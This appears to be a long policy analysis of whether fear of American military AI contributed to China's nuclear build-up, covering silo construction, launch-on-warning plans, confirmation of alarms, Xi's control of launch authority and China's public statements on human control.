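*The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Hiim, Fravel and Trøan, 2023) uses Chinese-language material to identify a newer fear that, as China's conventional forces grow stronger in East Asia, the United States may be more tempted to use a few small nuclear weapons to avoid losing a war. American development of lower-yield warheads made this seem more likely to Chinese writers. The Pentagon dates Chinese concern about such an attack on a Taiwan invasion fleet to late 2018.

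Chinese military writing also gives some direct evidence about silos. In 2018 and 2019, authors mostly affiliated with the Rocket Force's engineering university debated how to make land-based missiles more survivable. Some preferred mobile launchers, while others wanted a mix of road, rail and silo basing. A 2019 article urged China to step up work on silos "to ensure effective deterrence". The National Defence University's 2020 textbook kept mobile missiles as the main direction but said that silos could complement them.

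The silos also protect the mobile launchers, because an attacker would have to use some of its limited warheads on the silos. By the estimates given earlier, destroying the 350 new silos would take about 700 American warheads. Attacking China's 132 mobile ICBM launchers would take another 1,320, even if each launcher were confined to one road. The United States has about 1,670 warheads deployed on its long-range forces, enough to attack the silos or the launchers, but not both. Even empty silos would protect the launchers if American planners could not tell which ones were empty.

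This reasoning works whether software or human analysts find the launchers, so the silos do not show that China feared AI.

The wish to retaliate explains some of China's other choices less well. Its submarines are noisy, its bombers are easy to attack on the ground, and its liquid-fuel DF-5s are probably less survivable than its solid-fuel missiles. In 2017 a Chinese scholar suggested using the submarines for training rather than nuclear patrols. But Kristensen and colleagues report that China is building more Type 094 submarines and a new class, the Type 096. If China's government were convinced that AI would soon expose submarines, it would have even less reason to build them, unless it expected the new ones to be much quieter.

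### A new main adversary

Zhang agrees that American counterforce and missile defences are behind the build-up, but adds a reason for its timing. Using Chinese-language sources that Western scholars have largely neglected, Zhang argues that China has always sized its nuclear force against the country its leaders saw as the main threat, which after 2011 was the United States.

China built its existing force against the Soviet Union, and that force was of little use for deterring the United States. As late as 2019, most of its warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. China needed, in effect, a second deterrent with much longer range and a better chance of surviving an American attack. This explains why so much of the expansion consists of ICBMs. A fast build-up therefore does not by itself show a change of strategy, because China could have kept the same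 standard for retaliation and applied it to a different country.

Zhang's explanation accounts for the timing of the build-up better than for the number of silos. China would have needed more long-range missiles after 2011, but the change of adversary does not explain why it dug 320 desert silos rather than, say, 100. That number depends on how many missiles the leaders expected to lose in a first strike and how many warheads they expected American defences to stop. An official who believed that AI would help the United States find mobile launchers would have expected to lose more missiles and so wanted more silos. Zhang's account is consistent with this, but Zhang does not name AI as a separate cause of the build-up.

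### Perceived weakness and American pressure

Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, makes the most direct challenge to explanations based on American weapons. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) accepts that Chinese planning has been influenced by American capabilities, including more accurate warheads, missile defences, conventional missiles near China and better surveillance, especially from space. But Zhao thinks these are "unlikely the main drivers of China's current nuclear buildup", and gives four reasons.

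American capabilities improved gradually and fairly openly, while China began three large silo fields almost at once. China had not expanded its forces significantly after Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983, or after George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002.

Zhang's history weakens this argument. China did not regard the United States as its main adversary in 1983 or 2002, so its calm in those years is a poor guide to how it would react later. A sudden advance in American AI might explain a sudden Chinese response better than the slow growth of missile defence does, but AI's fastest progress came after China had started digging missile silos.

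**The choice of silos.** Zhao argues that a country worried mainly about missile defence has more cost-effective options than hundreds of silos. It could build missiles that manoeuvre, add better decoys, or attack from directions that American radars do not cover well. Russia, which also worries about missile defence, developed unusual delivery systems, though Zhao notes that it already had a large arsenal and was under treaty limits.

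China has tried this approach too. In 2021 it tested a glider that appears to have travelled part of the way in orbit, and the Pentagon attributes such work partly to concern about missile defence. Zhao also concedes that silos can help prevent a disarming first strike. The choice of silos is therefore evidence against missile defence as the main cause, but not against fear of a counterforce strike, which is the kind of fear American AI would increase.

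The build-up surprised senior Chinese experts, some of them military. Shortly before foreign researchers found the silos, these experts were arguing that China's nuclear deterrent was still largely credible and needed only modest improvement. When Zhao was writing, many still could not explain, even in private, the military reason for the build-up.

Of the four points, this one most damages the AI explanation. The best evidence of Chinese fear of American AI comes from specialists' articles. If the specialists neither expected the build-up nor understood it, their articles are a poor guide to why Xi ordered it. Leveringhaus (2025) also argues that Chinese nuclear experts now play a smaller role.

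Zhao reasons that if American weapons had been the main cause of the build-up, Beijing could have said so and put pressure on Washington. Instead, Chinese state media said the silos were windmills, and officials later denied a significant expansion and said China was modernising for "reliability and safety reasons". The same argument applies to American AI. But Beijing has since blamed American policy much more openly, in its November 2025 white paper, and a government worried about the survival of its missiles might not want to say so publicly.

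Zhao himself argues that Xi decided on an initial expansion because he expected relations with the United States to get worse. When they did, Xi came to see an existential threat and sped up the expansion. In a more recent essay, which Semafor summarised in May 2026, Zhao says the build-up came largely from a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. On this view, a larger arsenal would make Washington less confident of its dominance and more willing to accept China's political system and interests.

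On this view, China is expanding its arsenal to influence American politicians in peacetime. Suppose China could already count on 20 warheads surviving a first strike, and thought 20 were enough to deter a nuclear attack. Building 300 more would add little to that deterrence, but it might still be worthwhile if Xi believed that American presidents respected countries with large arsenals and pushed around those with small ones.

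Zhao shows that every Chinese leader since Mao has valued nuclear weapons for political reasons. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without them China would not have had its international standing, and in 2016 Xi called them a "strategic pillar" of great-power status. But a belief these leaders all shared cannot by itself explain why only Xi expanded the arsenal so much. To explain that, Zhao points to two changes under Xi, the expectation of conflict and the removal of earlier limits on the military.

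There is some independent evidence that China abandoned the limits on its nuclear forces. According to Cheng, the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, compared the 2017 and 2020 editions of the National Defence University textbook and found that the newer edition had dropped references to those limits.

Zhao's account of decision-making leaves one way that fears of US military AI could have affected the build-up. Xi gave the PLA a broad mandate and shielded it from outside scrutiny, so its planners may have had considerable freedom over details such as basing. Their fears about AI could then have influenced how the Rocket Force carried out the build-up, even if university scholars had no influence on it. For those details, premise 3 would depend more on what PLA officers believed about AI than on what Xi believed.

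### Leverage, status and parity

Other analysts think China wants its nuclear weapons to do more than prevent nuclear attack. Kakihara (2026), in *The Strategic Intent behind China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues that they now shield conventional operations. If China's ability to destroy American cities is certain, a US president may hesitate to defend Taiwan, and China gains more freedom to use force nearby. Political scientists call this the stability–instability paradox, because making all-out nuclear war less likely can make smaller wars more likely.

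Kakihara combines existing theories into a three-phase model and compares it with China's forces, doctrine and signalling. In the model, China relied on minimum deterrence while it was weak, has now moved to confrontation and the pursuit of parity, and may later seek superiority. The model fits the record of growth, but it is hard to refute because Kakihara describes the phases as flexible responses to changes in national power. A pause in the build-up could therefore count as adaptation as easily as an acceleration.

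In *Implications of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Modernization for the United States*, Lee and Lee (2025) argue that China uses its growing arsenal to coerce its neighbours and to make American allies such as Japan doubt that the United States would risk nuclear war for them.

Chinese sources contain little direct discussion of a nuclear shield. If a shield were the main aim of the build-up, China would probably also plan its nuclear and conventional operations more closely together, and there is little sign of that. These objections are modest, since a government might well keep such an aim quiet.

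The shield theory is also compatible with the AI explanation. Nuclear missiles can serve as a shield only if they would survive an attack, so a government that wanted one would worry about American tracking at least as much as a government that wanted only to retaliate. Gerald Brown, for example, the former State Department analyst who told *The New York Times* about Beijing's worries over AI, had written in 2021 that China's nuclear forces were meant to deter foreign intervention around Taiwan.

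The claim that China is seeking numerical parity with the United States is weaker. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider 2026) quotes a statement that China may reach parity within four or five years. To match the American stockpile of 3,700 in five years, China would have to add about 616 warheads a year, six times its fastest recent pace. Matching just the 1,770 deployed American warheads would require adding 230 a year and deploying every warhead China owns. Both rates are far above what the Pentagon's forecast for 2030 implies. Cheng judges that parity is probably not China's goal, and Zhang considers it out of reach.

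The same missiles fit several of these motives. In the Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* (2023), Cunningham argued that the visible changes do not clearly show what arsenal China wants or why. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) cites China's July 2026 missile launch into the Pacific, only its third such test, as a sign of continuing uncertainty about its motives.

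### The missing test of the AI explanation

No published study appears to have tested the AI explanation directly and rejected it. The case against it is mostly that AI is absent from the lists of causes analysts have considered.

Logan and Saunders (2023) give the most systematic of these lists in *Discerning the Drivers of China's Nuclear Force Development*. They set out six models of what China might be trying to do and predicted what forces each would produce, along with other signs such as how sensitive China would be to American policy and how it would make decisions. They then checked the predictions against secondary literature, Chinese sources and open-source data.

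| Model | China's aim | Support found |
|---|---|---|
| Secure second strike | Keep a deterrent that survives as American weapons improve | Strong |
| Nuclear shield | Also deter limited nuclear use and American intervention | Strong |
| Great-power status | Have a force like the American and Russian ones | Strong |
| Bureaucratic politics | No single aim; the force results from bargaining between institutions | Weak |
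| Theatre deterrence | Be able to carry out battlefield nuclear strikes | Least |
| Nuclear superiority | Dominate other nuclear powers | Least |

AI is missing from the table, but so are missile defence and conventional strike. Logan and Saunders compared China's possible aims, and treated American technologies only as reasons why an aim becomes harder to achieve. Fear of American AI would belong to their secure second-strike model, which covers both actual and projected advances in American capabilities. Their strong evidence for that model is therefore consistent with AI being a cause but does not support it, because the model would fit the evidence equally well if missile defence were the only advance that mattered.

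Zhao comes closest to rejecting AI as a cause, because Zhao considers better American surveillance a secondary factor. But Zhao does not separate AI from satellites, and factors that are "unlikely the main drivers" could still have contributed. The four reasons are also about American weapons in general. Zhao does not ask whether China would have built fewer silos if American software had been worse.

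The Pentagon's 2022 report on the Chinese military lists American advances that worry Beijing, including missile defence, hypersonic weapons, conventional strike, space-based surveillance and cyberweapons. The report does not list AI, though AI could make each of these more dangerous.

If a survey of China's motives leaves out fear of US military AI, that is only weak evidence that the fear played no part in the build-up, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an analyst thinks it 50 percent likely that the fear contributed. If it did, the chance that a survey would leave it out might be 70 percent, because authors tend to work from the categories already in use. If it did not, the chance might be 95 percent. The omission would then lower the analyst's estimate to about 42 percent.

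A direct test could provide much stronger evidence. To use invented figures, say the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting the fear's influence if it existed and a 10 percent chance of reporting it if it didn't. A negative result would then lower the same estimate to about 18 percent. Adding more lists would not make up the difference, because the lists draw on one another. Cheng draws on Zhao and on Logan and Saunders, and Kakihara also cites Logan and Saunders.

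### Comparing the dates

The dates are better evidence against the AI explanation than the lists are.

| Period | China's nuclear forces | Chinese writing on AI and nuclear stability |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–15 | Calls for faster work on early warning; plans to use it for launch on warning | None in the published surveys |
| 2015–16 | Leaders decide on the scale of the new force | None in the published surveys |
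| 2018–19 | Rocket Force authors debate silos | Chen and Zhu write about weakened deterrence; CISS warns about counterforce |
| 2020–21 | Digging starts at three silo fields; submarines begin near-continuous patrols | PLA authors warn of drone swarms and cyberattacks |
| 2022–24 | The stockpile passes 400, 500 and then 600 warheads | The literature grows |
| 2025–26 | Production of warheads slows | Ding and Jiang forecast a Chinese response; PLA researchers publish the 90-second estimate |

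Early warning is the clearest example of a programme that AI did not start, though AI may have added to the reasons for it since. Kulacki found in March 2015 that Chinese planners already intended to build warning systems that would let them launch before American warheads landed, and that they had missile defence and fast conventional strike in mind.

The submarine programme did not begin because of AI either. China started work on missile submarines in the late 1950s and already had Type 094s in 2017, when the Chinese scholar suggested using them for training.

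The evidence on the silos is less clear. Zhang dates the decision on their scale to before any of this writing on AI appeared. But digging began more than three years after that decision, and Zhao describes an initial decision followed by an acceleration as relations got worse. If leaders enlarged the plan in 2018 or 2019, they could have heard about American AI by then. CISS published its warning six months before construction started, though a project of that size presumably took longer to plan. The two accounts therefore lead to different conclusions about AI, and only Chinese planning documents could settle which is correct.

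Since earlier classified studies remain possible, the dates make it unlikely that AI was the original reason for the build-up, without excluding it altogether.

They also rule out much less for the years since 2020. The literature was still "growing" when the European Leadership Network (2023) collected it, while China was adding warheads. However, the most alarmed articles appeared in 2025 and 2026, when warhead production was slower. If fear of AI were driving the size of the arsenal from year to year, one might expect production to speed up, although factories and fuel supplies may set the pace regardless of what leaders fear.

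Writing published after a decision may also be an attempt to justify it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), an American think tank, describes one reading of Chinese policy in which China matches its forces to a threat that its strategists "claim to fear", a phrase that leaves open whether the fear is sincere. A government that had already decided to expand its arsenal for political reasons could cite American AI as a further justification.

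### AI as part of the older fears

Supporters of the AI explanation can reply that it is compatible with explanations based on missile defence or conventional strike, because AI makes those threats worse. It helps to find mobile launchers, so fewer missiles would survive for the defences to stop. An analyst who says that China fears counterforce may therefore already be describing a fear of AI.

Chinese sources give this reply some support. Li Bin, writing for Brookings, says the United States is trying to monitor China's mobile missiles from space, which would suppress China's land-based retaliation. Monitoring every launcher would require software to sort the images. The Jamestown Foundation survey reports an argument that American use of AI in nuclear command strengthens counterforce and so raises the requirements for China's "strong strategic deterrent system". Xi had used nearly the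 same phrase in 2022 (quoted in Yuan 2026). But the scholars, not Xi, made the connection to AI, and Chinese academics often attach their subject to a leader's slogan.

The reply could also be political. An American lead in AI might make China look weak, whether or not the software could find Chinese launchers. If Xi thinks that apparent weakness invites pressure, AI would then strengthen the motive that Zhao describes, although Zhao does not make this argument.

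An example shows why AI and missile defense are hard to separate as causes. Suppose China has 100 mobile missiles with one warhead each, and an American first strike would destroy 80 of them without AI and 95 with it. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit, as in Pimpale's essay. If 20 warheads survive, it can fire four interceptors at each of 11 but none at the other nine. If only five survive, it can fire eight at each.

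| American capability | Warheads that survive the strike | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tracking, no missile defence | 20 | 20 |
| Missile defence only | 20 | about 9.5 |
| AI tracking only | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 5 | almost none |

Together, AI and missile defence remove nearly all of China's 20 warheads. If missile defence is counted first, it accounts for about 10.5 of them and AI for the other 9.5. If AI is counted first, it accounts for 15 and missile defence for 5. AI's share of the damage is thus three-quarters if it is counted first and a little under half if it is counted second, and neither figure is more correct. China's fear of missile defence came first. A Chinese planner who then learned about AI would have seen it remove the last 9.5 warheads, which might be more alarming than a larger loss because it would leave almost nothing.

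This reply is probably the best version of the AI explanation, but it implies that China would have had strong reasons to build more missiles even without AI, and that AI threatens those missiles only in combination with American satellites, missiles and interceptors. It also doesn't resolve the problem of timing, because the older fears were already having an effect in 2015 and AI can have strengthened them only later. If AI matters only by strengthening other threats, a limit on interceptors or missiles might reduce the fear of AI without mentioning AI.

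The reply also makes the AI explanation harder to test. If fear of counterforce includes fear of AI, then any Chinese text about vulnerable launchers seems to support the AI explanation, even texts from the 1990s that had nothing to do with AI. To avoid this, supporters of that explanation would have to estimate how much AI adds, for instance by claiming that China would have dug 250 desert silos instead of 320 if American software had stayed as it was in 2015. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate. Analysts who attribute the build-up to missile defence and precision strike have the same difficulty in reverse, since they have not shown how much of the threat China sees in those weapons comes from the software that would guide them.

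## Early warning, alert levels and human control in China's posture

A government that feared missing an attack would want earlier warning, quicker launch procedures and software to help with both. China has been working on all three, so the fear ought to be easier to see in this work than in the size of the arsenal. Under its old posture, China planned to retaliate after an enemy's warheads had landed, so a few minutes' notice would have changed nothing. In 2019 the Pentagon still described launching on warning as a Chinese aspiration. In 2023 it was describing how China was putting the idea into practice, according to Gorgoń's *Launch on warning* (2026).

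### From detection to launch

Chinese sources call launch on warning an "early warning counterstrike". It would begin with satellites detecting the heat of a rocket's exhaust. China publicly describes these satellites as tests of communications technology. The Pentagon knew of at least one in 2019 and thinks there were probably five by early 2025. It says they can detect an ICBM about 90 seconds after launch, and an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes.

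Large ground radars would pick up the missile later in its flight. Gorgoń reports at least seven, built at six sites since 2009, with a range that Chinese sources put at about 4,000 kilometres. Officers would then combine the satellite and radar data and judge whether the attack was real, how big it was and where it was heading.

The decision to launch a nuclear attack would go to the Central Military Commission. Kania (2019), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, thought only Xi could, in all likelihood, authorise one. Xi would now have few experienced people to consult. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, reports that by August 2026 his purges had reduced the commission to two members, himself and Zhang Shengmin, a discipline officer who has never commanded troops in the field.

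A launch order would probably go straight from the commission to the missile units, bypassing the regional commands. Kristensen and colleagues describe a six-stage sequence that analysts have pieced together. It starts with everyday readiness, followed by three rising levels of preparation. At the highest level, designated base commanders may launch once a formal order arrives. A preparatory order then sets the exact timing, and the formal order follows. This sequence suits a crisis that builds over days. To launch on warning, a unit would need to have completed most of the sequence before the alarm.

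By a rough estimate, a radar near the target would detect an American ICBM only about 12 minutes before impact at best. This assumes the missile takes 30 minutes to travel 10,000 kilometres, an average of about 330 kilometres a minute.

| Minutes after launch | Event | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | A satellite detects the launch | 28.5 |
| 4 | The alert reaches a command centre | 26 |
| 18 | A radar near the target detects the missile | 12 |
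| 30 | The warhead lands | 0 |

Xi's decision, the order and the launch must all happen within the time shown in the last column. If he waits for the radar, he loses 14 of his 26 minutes. A radar 1,000 kilometres in front of the target would recover about three of those minutes. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, and the satellite alert would leave him about six.

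The system is also fragile. Gorgoń points out that losing one satellite in a network of only three could blind the whole system, which gives an enemy a reason to attack the satellites early. Five would be better, but Chinese analysts say they need more sensors to confirm an attack with confidence.

### Warheads in storage

China can launch on warning only if its missiles already carry warheads, and most of its warheads are in storage. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security says that being able to launch promptly would be a major departure from this practice. On an ordinary day in 2026, China could probably have launched only a few dozen warheads at short notice, some of them from submarines.

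China could arm many more missiles in a crisis. Brigade personnel at the three new silo fields probably fit the warheads on site, and underground facilities there may store them. The Rocket Force also practises "high alert duty", in which a battalion stands ready to launch rapidly. But as Kristensen and colleagues note, such drills do not require real warheads, and Xi's purge of Rocket Force leaders makes it unlikely that he would hand warheads over to the military in normal times. So the "rudimentary" capability that Logan and Saunders describe is probably one that China would activate in a crisis.

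Chinese missile crews are training to launch before incoming warheads arrive. In an exercise in November 2021, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The standard procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the crews to launch from where they were. Gorgoń describes another drill in which a brigade fired its missile and dispersed a minute before the enemy warheads were due. Yang Chengjun, a retired Rocket Force strategist, claimed that reaction times had fallen "from days and hours to minutes".

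Whether any of this reflects fear of American AI depends on which missiles China wants to launch quickly. Accurate American warheads are reason enough to launch silo-based missiles quickly, and better software for finding targets makes no difference to the silos' vulnerability because American planners already know where they are. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* models a first strike on the new silo fields with every silo loaded and every missile armed, and expects no more than two or three missiles to survive. Unless China can launch before the warheads land, the silos make an attack more demanding but hardly improve its ability to retaliate. The Pentagon thinks the missiles already in the silos are "very likely intended to support" an early warning counterstrike, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable Pentagon report* (2025).

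Mobile launchers would be more revealing, because they are supposed to survive by hiding, and a plan to fire them on warning instead of dispersing them would suggest that China no longer trusted hiding. The 2021 exercise looks a little like such a plan. But a launcher can travel only about five kilometres in five minutes, so the commander had a good reason to fire even if he thought American satellites could not find hidden launchers. The published account also leaves out whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear or conventional.

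### Does it fit no first use?

Whether launch on warning is compatible with China's no-first-use policy depends on when a nuclear attack begins. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, says China could counterattack once it was certain that an enemy had launched nuclear missiles, even before they detonated. On this reading, the enemy has already struck first. But in 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said that launch on warning violates no first use and called on all nuclear powers to abandon it. China has not publicly resolved the contradiction.

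In a report to the April 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, China promised a counterstrike "in the event that the country suffers a nuclear attack". This latest official wording does not make clear whether China would launch while warheads were still incoming or only after they had landed.

The academy's reading is reasonable if the warning is correct, but if it is a false alarm, China will have used nuclear weapons first, even if Xi believed an attack was under way when he gave the order. The academy tries to guard against this by requiring certainty, but no warning system can provide that in a few minutes.

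Sensors also cannot detect what kind of warhead a missile carries. This hardly matters for American ICBMs, which carry only nuclear warheads, but it does for cruise missiles. A Chinese expert wrote in the *Global Times* in 2022 that once a Tomahawk is in the air, it is virtually impossible to tell whether it is nuclear or conventional. If China responded to a conventional Tomahawk with nuclear weapons, it would break its no-first-use pledge under any interpretation. Cheng finds that China is probably adopting an early warning counterstrike, but still appears to follow no first use in both doctrine and operations.

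### Confirming an alarm

Richter and Tom argue that China, unlike the United States, probably does not require two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before it launches its own missiles. China has the satellites and radars to apply such a rule, but the PLA's writings stress speed, and Chinese engineers are trying to merge the data from different sensors into one result. People connected with the PLA's missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, produced one such study, which aimed to make the recognition of ballistic missiles faster and more automatic. Papers from 2017 and 2018 used AI models for similar purposes.

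Richter and Tom also found that nearly all of Chinese authors' proposals for dealing with false alarms are technical, such as comparing radar scans or using AI. They found no specific proposals for political or legal safeguards, and infer that the PLA prefers technical fixes because rules would slow it down.

The timetable above supports them, since a government that fears losing its missiles would find it hard to accept a rule that takes up 14 of the 26 minutes. The inference from the journals is weaker, because engineering journals publish engineering solutions, and a rule about when Xi may launch would be in classified orders. China publishes little about its nuclear command beyond general principles, so the journals might look much the same if it had a strict confirmation rule.

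The research on merging data may also be intended for missile defence. Chinese work on detecting cruise missiles is mainly for shooting them down, and software that recognises ballistic missiles could have the same purpose. According to Kania, when a state electronics company displayed a new warning system at the 2018 Zhuhai air show, it said the system would support both "strategic counterattacks and anti-missile operations".

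Richter and Tom acknowledge that merging data does not rule out a confirmation rule, and that nobody can judge the matter with high confidence from public sources. They would change their minds if evidence showed that the merged result was only advisory, that separate programs assessed each kind of sensor, or that Chinese leaders were discussing false alarms more. They found few such signs. Their conclusion that China probably has no strict confirmation rule is a fair reading of thin evidence, but it does not establish how China would behave.

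Richter and Tom are more reassuring about automated retaliation, which they think China is unlikely to have. Such a system would be the most extreme answer to the fear of a false negative, because it would work even if an attack killed the leaders before they recognised it. The Soviet Union built something close to this, called Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass the authority to launch to local commanders. Richter and Tom cite a 2021 *PLA Daily* article that warned against automated retaliation and Xi's public commitment to human control. Neither would prevent China from building such a system in secret, but Xi also has good reason to keep the power to launch for himself.

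### Less confident states and riskier AI

Horowitz argues that the less confident a nuclear power is in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A country that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike gains more from speed and may accept software that is fast but less reliable.

His examples fit the theory, but he chose them to illustrate it, not to test it. The United States has a secure second strike, and its officials have been unenthusiastic about using AI in core nuclear tasks. Russia feels weaker in conventional forces and has shown interest in putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. He expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted by automation. He says the evidence to test such claims does not exist yet.

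If he is right, American AI could push China towards riskier AI of its own. Software that seemed able to find Chinese launchers would lower China's confidence and so give it more reason to automate its early warning. Chen and Zhu of Tsinghua University similarly warned in a 2018 report, which Saalman summarises, that the resulting arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI systems.

Horowitz would predict that a country unsure it could retaliate after a nuclear first strike will take risks that a more confident country avoids. China should be a good test, because it has long had this doubt. If Richter and Tom are right about confirmation, China is taking a risk that the more confident United States avoids, which fits the prediction. But China may be taking that risk simply because its warning system is newer.

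The evidence on AI itself supports the theory less. In 2019 Kania found no unambiguous evidence that the PLA had put AI into its nuclear command and control. Saalman's 2026 survey lists many Chinese systems that may use AI. A state missile company began working in 2015 on software that combines data from several radars to recognise targets. The Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the path of hypersonic gliders. Nearly all of the examples involve sensing, guidance or planning, and the sources often leave unclear what the AI does. Nothing in the sources shows software deciding to launch. Saalman also lists a wide range of American uses of AI in and around nuclear forces, so China does not stand out as taking more risks.

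The theory also makes a prediction in the other direction, that a larger arsenal should make China more confident and so more cautious with AI. Horowitz mentions in a footnote that larger arsenals may reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI, and Kristensen and colleagues think a bigger force might make Chinese leaders less likely to overreact. Yet Chinese interest in military AI grew in the same years as the arsenal. AI was also improving rapidly then, which would have attracted any military, confident or not. Researchers cannot separate the effect of the larger arsenal from that of better AI by studying one country whose systems are secret.

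### Xi's wish to keep control

A leader who fears a surprise attack may also fear his own officers, and that can make AI either more or less attractive. According to Horowitz, autocrats like to centralise the use of force, so they should be reluctant to delegate it to machines. But they also distrust their soldiers, who might refuse an order that a machine would carry out. He thinks this distrust could outweigh that reluctance and make autocracies more willing to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces. He adds in a footnote that the logic of centralisation applies especially to Leninist states such as China, which tend not to set rival armed forces against each other.

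The two motives apply to different parts of the chain. Automating the steps between Xi and the missiles, such as checking and transmitting his order, would strengthen his control because fewer people could obstruct the order, but automating the launch decision would weaken it because a launch could happen without him. A suspicious leader might therefore want AI to handle many of the steps below him but not the decision to launch. Even then, he would depend on software for information about the attack.

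Lim's search of more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles provides some evidence of how the PLA talks about human control of AI. The number of articles that gave the human commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles on AI in general rose from 967 to 2,513, so those on the commander's authority grew somewhat faster, from about 4.7 to 6.1 per hundred AI articles. The usual argument in *PLA Daily* is that only a human can bear responsibility for war.

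Lim's keyword counts show how often a phrase appears, but not what each author meant by it. The articles are also about command in general, not nuclear launch. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, so Lim treats the results as evidence of the institution's commitments, not of officers' private beliefs. Lim also finds it contradictory that Xi is removing the experienced commanders whose judgement the newspaper calls irreplaceable, and appears to hope that AI will make up for some of the loss.

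### What China has said about human control

China's public commitments have become more specific about nuclear weapons and then less so:

- **December 2021.** In a position paper at the United Nations, China said that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. It did not say which systems were relevant.
- **November 2024.** Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people must stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman calls this an advance because it officially applied the principle to nuclear systems.
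- **November 2025.** In its white paper on arms control, China again wrote that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control, without singling out nuclear ones. The English version also introduced the term "human primacy".

The white paper did not withdraw the 2024 commitment, and nuclear weapons surely count as relevant weapons. Broad wording is also natural in a discussion of military AI as a whole. But China could easily have repeated the nuclear wording and did not. It has also declined to endorse the REAIM Blueprint for Action, a 2024 international document that stresses human control over nuclear use. The US position has become less clear as well. The Trump administration issued no nuclear posture review in 2025, so it is uncertain whether the 2022 promise to keep a human "in the loop" still stands, although nobody has explicitly revoked it.

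In its April 2026 report to the review conference, China described its nuclear command as "highly centralized" and stressed the strict execution of the commission's orders, but did not mention AI in that passage. The Shenzhen summit in November produced no announcement on the subject.

Even the 2024 wording covers only the decision. China could keep the promise while using software to select the information Xi sees. People tend to trust such software too much. Horowitz cites experiments in which people who monitored a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. The first mistake is a false negative and the second can be a false positive, so a human in the loop may not prevent either.

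### The case for ordinary modernisation

China's warning system is not unusual for a major nuclear power. An American sensor in space first detected a missile launch in May 1963. The United States and Russia both have warning satellites and many solid-fuel missiles in silos that they can launch before an attack lands, and both insist that this is stabilising. Kristensen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that China wants something similar. They add that the new silos, sensors and drills do not prove a formal change of posture. China may only want to disperse its forces in time and be able to launch quickly in a crisis, though not necessarily on warning. It may also want the sensors for missile defence.

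The dates fit this reading better than one based on American AI. China was building the large radars by 2009, and in 2013 the academy's authors defended launching before detonation. Both came years before the first public Chinese writing on AI and nuclear stability. Even the use of AI to process warning data needs no special explanation, since any country designing a warning system today would consider it.

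Ordinary modernisation can itself reflect a fear of missing an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union built their warning systems because they feared a surprise attack, and China could have the same reason even without considering American AI.

An ordinary early-warning system can still be dangerous. The American system produced false alarms in 1980, and the Soviet system produced one in 1983. China is at the same stage, with few satellites and with software that engineers have to train largely on simulated attacks because there are no real ones. Once the system works, China can use it for more than silo-based missiles. If its leaders came to believe that American software could track their mobile launchers, they could decide to launch mobile missiles on warning too, and satellite images would not show the change.

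## What evidence would settle the question

China's larger arsenal, new silos and faster warning system would make sense whether or not its leaders feared American AI, so further buildup will not settle the dispute. Researchers need evidence that one explanation predicts and the others don't. The table compares three possibilities: fear of American AI is a main cause of China's posture, it only adds to older fears of missile defence and precision strike, or it plays no part.

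| Sign | Main cause | Adds to older fears | No part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership documents | Orders change force plans because of American AI | Orders mention AI as something that makes missile defence and precision strike worse | Orders treat AI only as a tool for the PLA |
| Timing | Plans change soon after briefings on American AI | Existing plans grow or speed up after such briefings | Plans follow interceptors, missiles or political relations |
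| Purchases | Nuclear missile units buy decoys made to fool recognition software | They buy general decoys and test some against software | They buy decoys against cameras, radar and human analysts |
| Mix of forces | Mobile launchers and submarines lose ground to silos, or launchers become disguised | All three continue, with more spent on hiding | The mix follows range, cost and prestige |
| Alert practice | Crews prepare to fire dispersed mobile missiles on warning | Launchers leave their garrisons sooner in a crisis | Only silo missiles launch on warning |
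| Talks | China gives something up for limits on AI-aided tracking | China wants AI limits in a package with missile defence | China raises missile defence, political relations or access to chips |

The answer may differ for different parts of China's nuclear posture. For example, fear of US military AI could have changed how China trains its launcher crews without leading it to build more silos.

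### Documents and dates

The best evidence would be a planning paper for the Central Military Commission that compared different assumptions about American software. If it recommended 200 silos assuming American software stayed at its 2015 level and 320 assuming it improved, it would directly answer the counterfactual in premise 4. No such paper is public. If one exists, only the planners who wrote it, the commission and perhaps a foreign intelligence service could have seen it.

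Senior officials talk about military AI in public. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had moved from a supporting role to a key one. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that he cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. So a serving minister was paying attention to American use of military AI, which is more than Xi's published speeches show. But the reported remarks are about warfare in general and are consistent with all three explanations.

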